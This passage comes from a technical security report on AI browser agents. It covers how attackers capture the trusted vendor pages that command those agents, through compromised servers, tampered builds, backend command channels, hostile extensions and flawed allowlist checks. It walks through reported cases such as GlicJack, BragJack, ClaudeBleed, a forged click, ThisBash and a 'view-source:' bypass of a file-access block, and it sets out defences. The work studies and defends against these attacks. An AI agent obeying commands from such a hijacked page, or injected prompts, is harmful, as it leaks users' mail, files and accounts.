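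The cleanest remedy for supplier-hosted sites is to put them on a separate domain. GitHub serves its customers' websites from `github.io` instead of `github.com`, but Squarcina and colleagues found that 13 other services, including WordPress and Tumblr, put customers' sites under the same domain as their own. An AI browser vendor could move its forum, event pages and CAPTCHA to a second domain that no allowlist mentions. Neither a flaw in one of those sites nor a forgotten DNS record on that domain would then give an attacker access to the agent. However, the two domains couldn't share sign-in cookies, and users might not recognise the second name. Naming the exact chat host in the allowlist gives the same protection while moving fewer websites, as long as no later feature brings the wildcard back.

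## Code execution on the vendor's servers and tampered suppliers

An allowlist that names only the chat host keeps an abandoned conference page from reaching the agent, but it doesn't protect against an intruder on the server that delivers the chat page. An attacker with server-side code execution, the ability to run programs on that server, can change what the vendor's real address serves while the DNS records stay the same and the browser still receives the vendor's own certificate.

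### From the server to the visitor's browser

When a browser opens a chat page, the server sends HTML that names the scripts the page needs, and the browser fetches them. An intruder can add a script to the HTML, edit an existing script file, or change the program that assembles the page for each visitor. The next browser to load the page runs the intruder's code on the vendor's origin, and in an AI browser that code can use the bridge.

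The victim only has to use the chat site as usual. The intruder doesn't need a new certificate, so monitoring the public certificate logs won't reveal the attack. The intruder can also send the altered page to chosen visitors only, so the vendor's staff may see a clean copy when they check.

Many sites keep their finished scripts in cloud storage, where an attacker needs only permission to replace a file. Attackers have altered ordinary websites both by replacing stored files and by running code on servers, but nobody has publicly demonstrated either method on an AI browser.

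### Why the page's own protections fail

Websites can restrict which scripts the browser runs. A Content Security Policy (CSP) is a list of permitted script sources that the server sends with the page. With Subresource Integrity (SRI), the page includes a hash for each script, which is a short fingerprint computed from the script's contents. If a script has changed, its hash no longer matches and the browser does not run it.

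A CSP can stop many XSS attacks, because an attacker who injects text into a page usually can't change the policy sent with it. But an intruder on the server can remove the policy, or replace an old hash with the hash of the altered script. The intruder may not even need to change the policy, since one that permits all scripts from the vendor's host also permits an altered script from that host.

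Hashes are more useful for files from an outside supplier. Suppose the vendor's chat page loads a statistics script from another company, and an attacker alters the file on that company's server. The file no longer matches the hash in the chat page, so the browser blocks it. However, the vendor must update the hash whenever the supplier releases a new version. Hashes would not have stopped ShadowPrompt, because the attacker's site loaded Arkose's old CAPTCHA page directly instead of through an Anthropic page that could have checked it.

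### React2Shell: one flaw on many servers

React is a library for building web pages, and Next.js is a popular framework based on it. Recent versions can run part of a site on the server. React converts data from a visitor's browser into objects the server's program can use, but it didn't check that data properly, so an attacker could send a request that made the server run the attacker's code.

React (2025) disclosed the flaw, CVE-2025-55182, and released a fix on 3 December 2025, four days after the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported it. The flaw became known as React2Shell and received the maximum severity score of 10.0. An attacker needed only one request and no account to exploit it. Condon (2025) confirmed in *Critical vulnerability in React and Next.js (CVE-2025-55182)* that the attack worked on default Next.js apps, so a site could be vulnerable without any mistake by its developers.

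Site owners had little time to install the fix. Davidson's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) dates the first genuine public exploit to about 30 hours after disclosure. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on the morning of 5 December.

Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports exploitation attempts within hours of disclosure, before any working exploit was public. Many of these attempts probably failed, since Davidson had warned that early "exploits" in circulation worked only on servers whose developers had already exposed dangerous functions. A capable group could still have written its own working exploit by then.

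Estimates of how many servers were exposed vary. The Shadowserver Foundation counted more than 165,000 vulnerable IP addresses and 644,000 domains as of 8 December, according to Sophos' *React2Shell flaw (CVE-2025-55182) exploited for remote code execution* (2025). Condon thought estimates in the millions were inflated because scanners had trouble recognising vulnerable sites. Davidson noted that some hosting companies blocked the attack in ways scanners couldn't detect.

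Cloudflare's firewall rules matched 582 million requests between 3 and 11 December, but some came from defenders. The most common signatures included those of Assetnote, a security scanner. Microsoft's *Defending against the CVE-2025-55182 (React2Shell) vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025) reports several hundred compromised machines among organisations using Microsoft's security software.

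*Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's computer emergency response centre (JPCERT/CC), describes a series of intrusions on one server. Intruders installed cryptocurrency-mining software on the afternoon of 5 December. Over the next two days, others added several backdoors, and on the evening of 7 December somebody replaced the site's public page with a warning to install the fix. The owner learned of the break-in when a user reported the warning, more than 54 hours after the first intrusion. An attacker who wanted to use an AI browser's bridge would leave the page looking normal.

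Criminals also used the flaw to attack visitors to websites. Blockaid's *React2Shell Exploitation Campaign Targeting Web3 Users* describes an attacker who added a script to legitimate sites, including health and games sites. The script asked visitors to connect their cryptocurrency wallets, then tried to get them to approve transactions that would steal their funds. Blockaid gives the number of sites as "dozens" in one place and "hundreds" in another. It traced only about $10,400 in losses, an average of $188 per transaction.

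The total may be low partly because each victim had to have a wallet and approve a transaction. Hacktron's Gmail attack on Comet required neither.

None of these reports names an AI browser vendor as a victim. Microsoft saw attackers searching compromised servers for OpenAI API keys, but OpenAI's customers keep these keys on their own servers, so attackers can steal them without breaking into OpenAI.

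### The Bybit theft

The largest known theft through altered web code hit Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. Bybit kept funds in a wallet that required several people to approve each transaction. They did this on a website run by another company, Safe{Wallet}. The attack took less than three weeks:

1. On 4 February 2025, a Safe developer downloaded a project posing as a stock-investment simulator, and the attackers gained control of the developer's laptop.
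2. By the next day, they were in Safe's Amazon cloud account. They used the developer's session tokens, temporary credentials that Amazon had issued after the developer passed a second sign-in check, so the attackers could skip that check.
3. By 19 February, they had altered a script on Safe's website. It changed only transactions from Bybit's wallet and from an address the attackers controlled, so Safe's other customers saw nothing unusual.
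4. On 21 February, three of the wallet's six authorised signers approved what looked like a normal transaction. The script had replaced it with one that gave the attackers control of the wallet.
5. The attackers emptied the wallet and removed the script from the site.

The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) reports Safe's findings about the laptop and the cloud account. Elastic's *Bit ByBit* uses copies of the site in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, to date the alteration and the clean-up. Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) describes the signers' approval and gives the loss as $1.46 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) rounds that figure up and attributes the theft to North Korean hackers.

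Bybit's own systems appear to have been sound. According to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*, the security company Sygnia found no break-in at Bybit and found that the signers' browsers had loaded the altered script from Safe's cloud storage.

An attacker could use the same method against an AI browser, though the Bybit attack did not involve one. Safe's page could not move Bybit's money by itself, so the attackers had to deceive three people. A page on an origin that an AI browser trusts can already send commands to the browser. If the vendor shows its approval buttons on that page, an intruder can also change what the user thinks they are approving, or click the buttons, as Weizman's script did in Dispatch.

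Elastic argues that SRI hashes would have made browsers reject the altered script. This is true only if the attackers could not also change the HTML containing the hashes. In Elastic's reconstruction, the whole website was in one storage area, so attackers who could replace the script could probably have changed the HTML too.

### Tampering with the build or a supplier

Developers usually combine their own code with packages from other people, and an automated build turns the result into the files that the site serves. If an attacker adds code before or during the build, the vendor publishes it as part of a normal release. Hashes computed after the build match the malicious file because they are computed from it.

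After the Bybit theft, *(Not So) Safe{Wallet}* (adnanthekhan, 2025) examined Safe's public build settings on the code-hosting site GitHub. It found no evidence that the thieves had used GitHub, but concluded that an attacker with one developer's credentials could have put a backdoor in Safe's releases, unless there were further checks that the public files didn't show.

Safe's test and production builds used the same cloud role, a set of permissions in its Amazon account, so someone who could run code in a test build could reach the storage used to prepare public releases. The build cache, which kept files from earlier builds to make later ones faster, was also a problem. An attacker who planted a file in the cache could get it into a release without changing the source code that other developers review. Attackers had used this method in December 2024 to put a backdoor in a release of Ultralytics,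 a Python package.

Attackers can also tamper with a supplier's package and reach every site that includes it. Adnanthekhan lists earlier incidents involving code from the cryptocurrency companies Ledger and Solana, with losses from the high six figures to the low seven figures. An AI browser vendor faces the same risk with any outside package in its chat page, even if its own servers are secure.

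### Commands from Comet's backend

An attacker might be able to control Comet's agent without altering a web page. During longer tasks, the extension receives commands from Perplexity's backend servers. Yashar and Shelev recorded this traffic while Comet sent an email.

The backend first requested that the agent start and sent the extension a signed token. The extension used the token to open a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so either side can send messages at any time. The clicks and pauses then arrived over this connection, each click with its screen coordinates.

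An intruder who controlled this backend could in principle send different clicks. The token wouldn't stop this, because the backend issues it. DNS and certificate checks would also pass, because the extension would be connected to Perplexity's real server. This attack is an inference from the design; Yashar and Shelev didn't try to take over the command channel.

The attacker would have to compromise the right servers. Those that deliver Perplexity's web pages may be separate from those that direct the agent, and a flaw in one doesn't necessarily give access to the other. The extension opens the connection only when a task begins, so the attacker could directly control only agents already at work. But the backend sends the request to start an agent, so the attacker might be able to start one when a user asks an ordinary question.

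This kind of attack would also be harder to investigate. Anyone can save a copy of a public web page, and archived copies helped establish when the attackers changed Safe's script. But commands sent over a WebSocket go privately to one user. Signing and publicly logging the page's code would not reveal these commands, because the code would be unchanged.

A vendor could build its agent's interface into the browser, as Brave did with Leo, but keep the planning on its servers. An intruder on those servers could then no longer alter the page but could still use the command channel.

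### How far each attack reaches

The table runs roughly from attacks on individuals to attacks that could reach every active user.

| Route | What the attacker must first obtain | Who is exposed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering on a local network | A position near the victim and a certificate the browser accepts | One person or office | Researchers simulated the result in Edge, but not an outsider getting past the certificate check |
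| Browser extension | An extension on the victim's computer that can change the vendor's site | People who install it | Demonstrated on Comet and Claude |
| XSS | A flaw in a page on a trusted origin | Usually people who open a link or visit the attacker's site | Demonstrated on Comet, Atlas and Claude |
| Dangling subdomain | An abandoned DNS record covered by a wildcard | People who open a link | Seen on other websites |
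| Domain hijack | Control of the domain's records | Everyone directed to the false site | Seen on cryptocurrency sites |
| Supplier or build tampering | Access to a package, an outside script or the build process | Everyone who loads the affected page | Seen in other software |
| Altered page on the real server | A server flaw or a credential that can replace files | Everyone who loads the page | Seen on other websites, including Safe's |
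| Backend commands | Control of the service that directs the agent | Users whose agents are connected | Argued for Comet |

Attackers usually need better access to reach more people, but React2Shell was briefly an exception. An attacker with a public exploit could take over an unpatched server with a single request, which is less work than Pedhapati and sudi needed to exploit OpenAI's forum. Attackers may also target only some of the people they reach. Safe's altered script reached all of the site's users, but the thieves had written it to rob only one customer.

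### Protecting the servers and the release process

React2Shell shows how little time a vendor may have to install a fix. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists 12 December as CISA's deadline for action, but the server in JPCERT/CC's case was compromised a week earlier. A vendor may therefore need to fix the chat site within hours or turn off the bridge until it does.

Firewall rules can block some attacks until the fix is installed. Cloudflare deployed rules against React2Shell, then added more to catch requests that got around them, and warned that the rules were no substitute for the fix. Installing the fix doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, so JPCERT/CC advises checking for a compromise as well. An AI browser vendor should compare the pages it is serving with the files it meant to publish.

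The vendor can also give the page that controls the agent its own host, cloud account and staff permissions, separate from those of the rest of its website. If the page consists only of static files, it needs no server-side React code, and React's advisory says that apps without such code were not vulnerable to React2Shell. Attackers can still replace static files, as they did with Safe's page.

A page of this kind therefore also needs strict limits on who can replace its files. Elastic recommends that developers have no direct write access to the live site and that only the automated release process can upload to it. It also recommends S3 Object Lock, an Amazon feature that stops people from deleting or altering existing versions of stored files. Someone with upload permission can still add a new version under the same name, and visitors would normally receive that one, so the limit on uploads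 is more important.

Requiring two people to approve each release would prevent an attacker with one stolen laptop from publishing a tampered release, provided the attacker can't bypass the release process. Adnanthekhan recommends combining this with a separate cloud role for production and a two-stage release process. The first stage builds the files and signs a record of them. The second checks the signature and publishes those exact files without running new code. Safe began signing its releases five days after the theft, but adnanthekhan found that an attacker inside the release process could still have signed a clean copy and uploaded a different one.

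None of these website controls would stop false commands from Comet's backend, so the extension would have to check commands itself. It could limit the agent to the sites needed for the task, refuse to open local files, and close the connection when the task ends. Clicks are harder to check, because coordinates alone don't show whether a button is "Next page" or "Send money". The extension would have to identify the button before clicking it and, for serious actions, ask the user to confirm in a window that neither the page nor the backend controls.

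The vendor would need to build these limits into the extension, since an intruder could change any rules the extension fetched from the compromised backend. The vendor should also keep the key for signing extension updates off that backend, or the intruder could publish an update that removes the limits.

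## Browser extensions that take over the trusted page

An attacker can use a browser extension to take over the trusted page on a user's computer, even if the vendor's servers, DNS records and published code are sound. The extension changes the page inside the browser, after the browser has checked the certificate and decrypted the traffic, so the vendor's staff would find nothing wrong on their servers.

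Guardio's tests on Opera worked this way, as did SquareX's test on Comet, which used an imitation of Perplexity's own extension. In 2026 researchers published five more reports, covering products from Google, Perplexity, Microsoft, Opera and Anthropic. All the reports describe tests rather than real attacks, and each attack requires the victim to already have a hostile or compromised extension installed.

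### Two ways into the page

Many useful extensions have to change web pages. A password manager fills in login forms, for example, and a translator replaces text. They do this with a content script, which is JavaScript that the browser adds to every page on the sites the extension specifies.

Chrome normally runs a content script separately from the page's own code. The script can read and change what the page displays, but if it sends a message to another extension, Chrome labels the message with the sending extension's name, so a bridge that accepts messages only from certain web pages would ignore it. However, a developer can ask Chrome to run the script in the page's "main world", together with the page's own scripts. Chrome then treats the script's messages as coming from the page.

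An extension can also interfere with the page's network traffic. Ad blockers do this with a Chrome feature called `declarativeNetRequest`. The extension gives Chrome a list of rules to apply to network requests. A rule can block a request, redirect it to another address or change the response headers.

An ad blocker might use a rule to swap an advertising script for a harmless one. A hostile extension could use the same kind of rule to swap one of the chat page's scripts for its own, and another rule to remove the Content Security Policy that would have blocked the replacement. The page then imports the attacker's script, which, like any imported script, runs with the page's full authority.

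### GlicJack: Chrome's Gemini panel

Google's Gemini app loads from the same web address whether a user opens it in an ordinary tab or in the Gemini panel at the side of the Chrome window. In a tab, it has no special privileges. In the panel, Chrome lets it read local files, take screenshots and use the camera and microphone.

Google accepts that extensions can change the app when it runs in a tab, as they can change any website, but they aren't supposed to be able to change it in the panel. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that Chrome also applied extensions' request rules in the panel, so an ordinary extension could run a script there and use the app's powers.

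In its report to Google, Unit 42 showed that such an extension could turn on the camera and microphone without asking the user, read local files and folders, and take screenshots of any https site. It could also fill the panel with a phishing page, which users might well trust because the panel is part of the browser. The user only had to click the button that opens Gemini.

Unit 42 reported the flaw, CVE-2026-0628 (also known as GlicJack), on 23 October 2025, and Google fixed it in early January 2026.

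Google's design is easier to protect from extensions than Comet's, because Chrome grants the powers only to a page that has the right origin and is in the panel. Google could therefore keep extensions out of the panel without restricting them in ordinary Gemini tabs. Edge is similar, because the Copilot page can command the browser only from inside an internal page. Comet and Claude's Chrome extension accept messages from ordinary tabs, where users expect their extensions to work, so their makers can't solve the problem by protecting a panel.

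### BragJack: the same idea on five products

The researcher who publicly described GlicJack in March 2026 later tried the idea on four more products. He did this for Forever Security, which sells protection for employees' computers. The combined work was published in September as BragJack.

The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) explains that the test extension needed only two common permissions, one to change web pages and one to use request rules. With these it put its own code into the page that each assistant obeys, such as `gemini.google.com` in Chrome or `perplexity.ai` in Comet. Forever Security listed what it could then do:

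| Product | Could it control the agent? | Other powers | CVE number | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | No | Local files, camera, microphone, screenshots, browser profile | CVE-2026-0628 | $7,000 |
| Comet | Yes | Local files, screenshots, browser profile, browsing history | None | $7,000 |
| Edge | Yes | None listed | CVE-2026-55945 | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Yes | None listed | None | $900 |
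| Claude in Chrome | Yes | None listed | None | $600 |

Forever Security also listed all five attacks as working without a click, which is doubtful. The Hacker News reports elsewhere in the same article that the extension gained access "with a single click", and Unit 42 reports that the Chrome attack required the user to open Gemini. The Chrome entry describes the browser before the January fix.

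The researchers considered Comet the worst case because Perplexity had given its agent such broad powers. Their extension could read any file on the computer. Forever Security is the only source for this result, but it is plausible because Hacktron had found in 2025 that one of Comet's test commands accepted local file addresses.

Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, reports that the extension could also make an agent summarise the user's emails and send them out. Forever Security calls this technique "prompt forcing". Unlike in ordinary prompt injection, the attacker controls the channel that carries the user's messages and can answer the agent's objections as the user.

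Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw on 2 July 2026, in version 150.0.4078.48. Trent lists patches from Google and Microsoft but mentions only bounties from the other vendors.

Of the two flaws with CVE numbers, the Chrome flaw got a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, according to The Hacker News, while the Edge flaw was rated 4.2. The Chrome flaw was clearly worse in exposing files and the camera. But 4.2 seems low for control of an agent in a signed-in browser, because Yashar and Shelev had already used code on the Copilot page to copy a private GitHub repository.

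### ClaudeBleed and its first patch

The flaw known as ClaudeBleed arose from the trust that Claude's Chrome extension placed in `claude.ai`. LayerX exploited it with a very small extension whose content script ran in the site's main world. Besides attacks involving emails and a shared Drive file, the researchers had Claude summarise the user's last five emails, send the summary to an outsider and delete the sent message.

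LayerX stresses that its extension had "zero declared permissions" and concludes that any extension could do the same. The formal permissions list was empty, but the claim is somewhat misleading. Chrome treats a content script as access to the sites it names, and normally warns the user at installation that the extension can read and change data there. An extension without access to `claude.ai` would have to gain it through an update, and Chrome usually asks the user to approve the new access.

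The dates in LayerX's own report are as follows:

- **22 April 2026:** Anthropic released version 1.0.69, the version LayerX tested.
- **27 April:** LayerX reported the flaw.
- **28 April:** Anthropic replied that it already knew of the problem and that a coming release would remove the code that received the messages.
- **6 May:** Anthropic released version 1.0.70, which still contained that code but required more approvals.

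The new approvals appeared in Claude's side panel, which Chrome isolates from web pages, so a script on `claude.ai` can't click its buttons. LayerX still found two ways around them. The researchers' script could wait until it detected that the user had turned on "Act without asking", a mode in which Claude doesn't request approval. The researchers could also open a second side panel that behaved as if that mode were on, even when the user had chosen "Ask before acting".

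Accounts differ on how quickly LayerX bypassed the patch. VentureBeat reported that the patch lasted less than a day, and *Open Sesame!*, a newsletter article on AI browser agents, said three hours. LayerX says only that it bypassed the patch "shortly after release", which doesn't support the three-hour figure. *Open Sesame!* also dates LayerX's disclosure to 7 May, the day after the patch. If that date is right, the bypass took about a day at most.

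CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension* gives the same report and patch dates as LayerX. Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment.

### Manifold's forged click

Later in May, Anthropic stopped accepting free text from the website and allowed it to request only the nine prepared tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) points out that this restricted the possible requests without restricting who could send them. Manifold Security, another security company, showed that a script could still start the tasks.

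Anthropic's extension ran its own content script on `claude.ai`. When the user clicked a particular button, the script read a task name from the button and opened the side panel with the matching prompt. But scripts can also generate clicks, and Anthropic's code didn't check the `isTrusted` property that browsers attach to every click, which is true only if the click came from real user input.

According to The Hacker News, Manifold demonstrated the flaw with six lines of code that created a button and clicked it. The log recorded the click as untrusted, but the extension opened the task anyway. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode, where the user still had to approve the task, and 9.6 with "Act without asking" turned on.

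The higher score seems too high. TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* describes one of the Gmail tasks, in which Claude looks for promotional messages and clicks their unsubscribe links. A script that starts this task can't change the task's wording, and LayerX's script could not read the side panel where Claude works. An attacker could therefore disrupt the user's accounts more easily than steal from them.

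An attacker could do more with the flaw by combining it with prompt injection. They could email the victim instructions for Claude, then forge a click that makes Claude read the inbox. This would work only if Claude followed the emailed instructions, and Manifold's published tests show the forged click but not the combined attack.

Manifold proposed a one-line fix that would reject any click without the `isTrusted` mark. This would stop Manifold's demonstration, but a hostile extension controls the whole page, so it could place an invisible copy of the button where the user is about to click and get a genuine click. Guardio's researchers got a real click in a similar way by redesigning Opera's old My Flow page.

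Manifold also found that the side panel would skip all approvals if its address contained `skipPermissions=true`. A red banner warned the user only after the session had started. At the time, only Anthropic's extension could create such an address, so an attacker would have needed another flaw. LayerX had opened a panel with similar powers in May, so Anthropic may have closed LayerX's route but left the setting in place.

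Manifold reported both problems on 21 May, and Anthropic acknowledged them the next day. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic closed the report on clicks because the ClaudeBleed report already covered the underlying problem and "remains open pending a complete fix". It classed the other report as informative, on the grounds that only its own extension set the parameter, for tasks the user had already chosen to run unattended.

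The Hacker News unpacked version 1.0.80, released eight versions later on 7 July, and found that the code was the same and both problems remained. Anthropic had not published a response by 14 July.

### ThisBash: from a website to another computer

In the attacks on Comet and on Claude's Chrome extension, the page sent commands to software in the same browser. Weizman's ThisBash attack instead used Dispatch, which carries instructions between devices signed in to the same Claude account. The attack worked even in a non-AI browser, as long as the victim was signed in to `claude.ai` and a hostile extension could run scripts on the site.

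The Claude website showed users no link to Dispatch, but a script on the page could still open it. A script could likewise use Copilot tools that the chat seemed to lack.

According to The Hacker News, the attack works only if the user has Dispatch turned on, the computer is awake and Claude Desktop is open. Nobody needs to be at the keyboard, because Weizman's script looked for an "Allow" button every second and clicked any it found.

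Weizman describes three levels of damage. In the first, an extension uses the attack to escape the limits of the browser on its own computer. In the second, it runs programs on another computer. In the third, an employee signs in to a personal Claude account on a work laptop, and an extension on their home computer can then reach their employer's source code and passwords.

He demonstrated only the first. The others seem likely to work, since Dispatch is meant for sending tasks to another device. Forever Security, which sells protection against this kind of attack, says it has seen personal accounts with cross-device Dispatch on its customers' work computers, but it gives no figure for how common this setup is.

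Anthropic accepted the report as valid on 19 May 2026, five days after receiving it, but closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had already found internally. On 13 October, it told the researchers that it planned to retire Dispatch by the end of the month. In early November, The Hacker News found that Anthropic's help page still listed Dispatch as available to existing users on some paid plans, but closed to new users.

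Retiring Dispatch may not end the problem. Weizman writes that extensions can carry out the same attack through two other features, Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions, which also let a website direct an agent on the user's computer. He did not include a test of this claim but promised a further report.

### Whether a malicious extension has already won

A common objection to this research is that a user who installs a malicious extension is already compromised. Even without an AI agent, an extension with access to every site can read the user's email when Gmail is open, copy what they type into their bank's login page and click buttons in their name.

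Unit 42 replies that this view comes from conventional browsers, where an extension has more privileges than a web page but fewer than the browser itself. An extension is allowed to change a page, but not to control the browser or another extension. The AI bridge lets an extension control the browser by controlling a page whose commands the browser carries out.

The difference is easiest to see by comparing what an extension could do with and without a bridge:

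| Aim | Without an AI bridge | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Read or send the user's email | Needs access to the email site | Access to `claude.ai` was enough (ClaudeBleed) |
| Take screenshots of other sites | Needs access to those sites, or a click on the extension | Possible through the trusted page in Chrome and Comet |
| Read local files | The user must turn on file access for that extension | Possible in Chrome and Comet |
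| Use the camera and microphone | The browser normally asks the user first | Possible in Chrome without asking |
| Run a program on the computer | Needs a helper program installed separately | Shown through Claude Desktop |
| Run a program on another computer | No ordinary way | Described for Dispatch but not shown |

The objection is therefore fairly strong for email and other websites if the extension already has access to every site. The agent mainly saves the attacker the work of writing code for each one. The objection is much weaker for an extension with access to only one chat site, which could otherwise have read little beyond the user's conversations there. It also fails for files, the camera and programs, which the browser protects even from extensions with access to every site.

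Users can check every extension carefully before installing it and still be exposed, because an attacker can use an extension that looked legitimate at the time. Unit 42 reports that criminals have bought or hijacked legitimate extensions and sent a hostile version to all existing users. According to The Hacker News' account of ThisBash, an attacker could also exploit a security flaw in a legitimate extension.

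The vendors' behaviour also counts against the objection. All five companies in BragJack paid a bounty and none treated the attack as out of scope, although it needed an installed extension every time. The bounties ranged from $600 to $7,000, so the companies evidently disagreed about how serious the attack was.

A company that makes its own browser can keep extensions off the trusted page. Chrome has long blocked them from the Chrome Web Store because a hostile script there might install more extensions, and Opera did the same for its privileged domains after CrossBarking. Perplexity could block other extensions from `perplexity.ai` in Comet. Users would then lose their password managers and translators on that site, which seems a minor inconvenience.

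Google decides what extensions may do in Chrome, so Anthropic can't stop other extensions from running code on `claude.ai`. Claude in Chrome therefore can't treat a message or a click from that site as proof of what the user wants. An approval in the side panel is better evidence, provided no web page can open the panel in a mode that skips approval.

Employers have more control than individual users. A Chrome policy lets administrators block extensions on named sites. A company could apply it to the chat sites its employees use and exempt the vendor's own extension. Malwarebytes recommends that individuals turn off "Act without asking", remove extensions they don't recognise, and disable Claude for Chrome on computers used for sensitive mail or business accounts.

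A user could also keep the AI agent in a separate Chrome profile with no other extensions, since Chrome installs extensions separately for each profile. This would have blocked ClaudeBleed and Manifold's forged click. ThisBash would still have worked if the user was also signed in to Claude in their everyday profile, because Dispatch accepted instructions from any browser session on the account.

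## Limiting which pages the agent obeys and what they may order

Anthropic can't stop other extensions from running code on `claude.ai`, but it can limit which pages its own extension accepts commands from and what those commands can do. Every vendor with a bridge has the same two options. Shortening the allowlist leaves an attacker fewer pages to capture, and restricting the commands makes a captured page less useful.

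### Shorter allowlists

Anthropic made the strictest change to an allowlist. Until 15 January 2026, its Chrome extension accepted prompts from any page on `*.claude.ai`, including the CAPTCHA host exploited in ShadowPrompt. It now accepts them only from the exact origin `https://claude.ai`. When Koi Security repeated its attack on 18 January, the extension rejected the message with the error "Untrusted origin".

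OpenAI made a smaller change to Atlas. According to the NVD entry, which came from OpenAI, the company narrowed access from `*.openai.com` to `*.chatgpt.com`. Pedhapati and sudi had found that Atlas allowed both, so OpenAI seems to have removed the first wildcard and kept the second. This removed the user forum's access, but an attacker could still have used any subdomain of `chatgpt.com`. Yashar and Shelev still listed `openai.com` as a way into Atlas in April 2026, but they show no test of their own on Atlas, so the NVD entry is probably more reliable.

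Perplexity's first fix is harder to assess. Hacktron confirmed that its attack on Comet no longer worked but didn't say whether Perplexity had repaired the logout page, shortened the allowlist or removed some of the commands. Perplexity's better-documented changes limit what Comet can do once it accepts a command.

| Product | Who can use the bridge after the fix | Routes closed | Routes still open |
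|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Pages on `https://claude.ai` | XSS, supplier code and dangling records on other subdomains | XSS on `claude.ai`, a hijack of its DNS records, an intruder on its server, other extensions |
| Atlas | Pages on `*.chatgpt.com` | The same flaws on `openai.com` and its subdomains | All of the above, plus flaws on any subdomain of `chatgpt.com` |
| Comet | Pages on Perplexity domains; exact list after the fix unclear | Hacktron's XSS attack | Probably all the routes open in Atlas, if the wildcard remains |

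Edge already trusted only one exact host when Yashar and Shelev examined it, but they could still command it by impersonating that host. Three months after Anthropic's January fix, LayerX also took control of Claude by running a script on `claude.ai`. The exact-origin check had to accept the script because it ran on the trusted origin.

### How allowlist checks go wrong

A short list is useful only if the software compares addresses with it correctly. Browser Use, a popular open-source program that lets an AI model operate a browser, got this comparison wrong. Its users can list the domains that the agent may visit. Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025), in *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*, describe how version 0.1.44 checked each address:

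1. It took the part between `//` and the next slash, which normally contains the host and port.
2. If that part contained a colon, it kept only the text before the first one, in order to remove the port.
3. It accepted the address if the remaining text was a listed domain or one of its subdomains.

However, a web address can include a username and password before the host. In the researchers' example, `https://example.com:pass@localhost:8080`, the username is `example.com`, the password is `pass` and the real host is `localhost`, the computer running the browser. The program kept `example.com`, found it on the list and let the agent open a service on the local machine.

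Mudryi and colleagues rated the flaw, CVE-2025-47241, at 9.3 out of 10, partly because this check was the project's only built-in limit on where the agent could go. The library that Browser Use relied on can return the host by itself, so the developers did not need to split the text. The same function allowed every address if the list was empty. A vendor that copied this design could lose all its limits if a settings file failed to load.

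This trick doesn't work on the bridges in Comet and Edge, because the browser supplies the sender's origin and an origin never includes a username. But any limit on where the agent may *go* involves reading an address, often one written by an attacker.

Even a correct check against a list of permitted sites can let data out. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, the security company Trail of Bits describes its tests of several unnamed products. In one test, the researchers told an agent to open a made-up subdomain of an allowed site, such as `leaked-data.wikipedia.org`, with the stolen text as the first part of the name. The page didn't exist, but the browser had to look up the name, and anyone watching unencrypted DNS traffic could read it. A wildcard in the list therefore lets an attacker send out small amounts of data.

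### Weaker commands

Atlas had no tool for reading page text, but its list of open tabs included full addresses, which exposed a GitHub login code. Listing only site names would have been enough for many tasks without exposing the code. Vendors should therefore limit what each tool returns as well as the number of tools.

Test commands are the easiest to remove because users don't need them. Perplexity could have left `RUN_IDLE_TEST` out of Comet's public release without losing a feature.

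Trail of Bits recommends replacing broad tools with ones for single services, such as a tool for Gmail. Anthropic took a related approach when it replaced free text from `claude.ai` with nine prepared tasks. Trail of Bits concedes that a vendor might need dozens of single-service tools and that the agent would be less useful on uncommon sites. The tools also need narrow functions, because a Gmail tool that can read every message gives an attacker as much of the mailbox as a general tool does.

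Perplexity needed two attempts to restrict Comet's access to local files. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes a test in which researchers sent a user a calendar invitation with instructions hidden below many blank lines. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the agent opened the researchers' website and followed further instructions there. It searched the user's folders, opened a file of dummy passwords and put the contents into the address of a page on the researchers' server.

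This was prompt injection, and Perplexity responded with a rule in the browser's code that stops the agent, but not the user, from opening `file://` addresses. Intelligibberish's *PleaseFix* (2026) reports that Perplexity first released the rule on 23 January 2026 and that somebody got around it four days later by putting `view-source:` in front of the file address. That prefix normally makes a browser show a page's code. The first version probably checked only whether an address began with `file://`, which would be another case of comparing text instead of working out where an address leads. Zenity confirmed on 13 February that the final version worked.

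This rule may not cover commands from a captured Perplexity page. In April, Yashar and Shelev published a direct call to Comet's `GetContent` tool that returned a local file, and in September Forever Security reported reading files through the same browser. Both may have run their tests before the February fix. If they didn't, the rule restricted the agent but not its tools. A vendor can avoid this gap by putting the rule in the code that opens addresses, which every command must use.

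Trail of Bits also proposes running the agent's tools in a separate browser session without the user's cookies. This would have stopped Hacktron's Gmail attack even if the attacker had full control of the Perplexity page, because Gmail would have shown a sign-in screen. But users would have to sign in again whenever they wanted the agent to work in one of their accounts.

A vendor could also limit how long a page can command the agent. In ShadowPrompt, the attacker's prompt could arrive at any moment. The browser could instead grant permission when the user submits a request in the browser's own window, restrict it to the sites needed for that task, and cancel it when the task ends. Code on a compromised page could then use the agent only during a suitable task and only on that task's sites. This is an inference from the attacks, not a test result.

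### Comet's check on where a prompt came from

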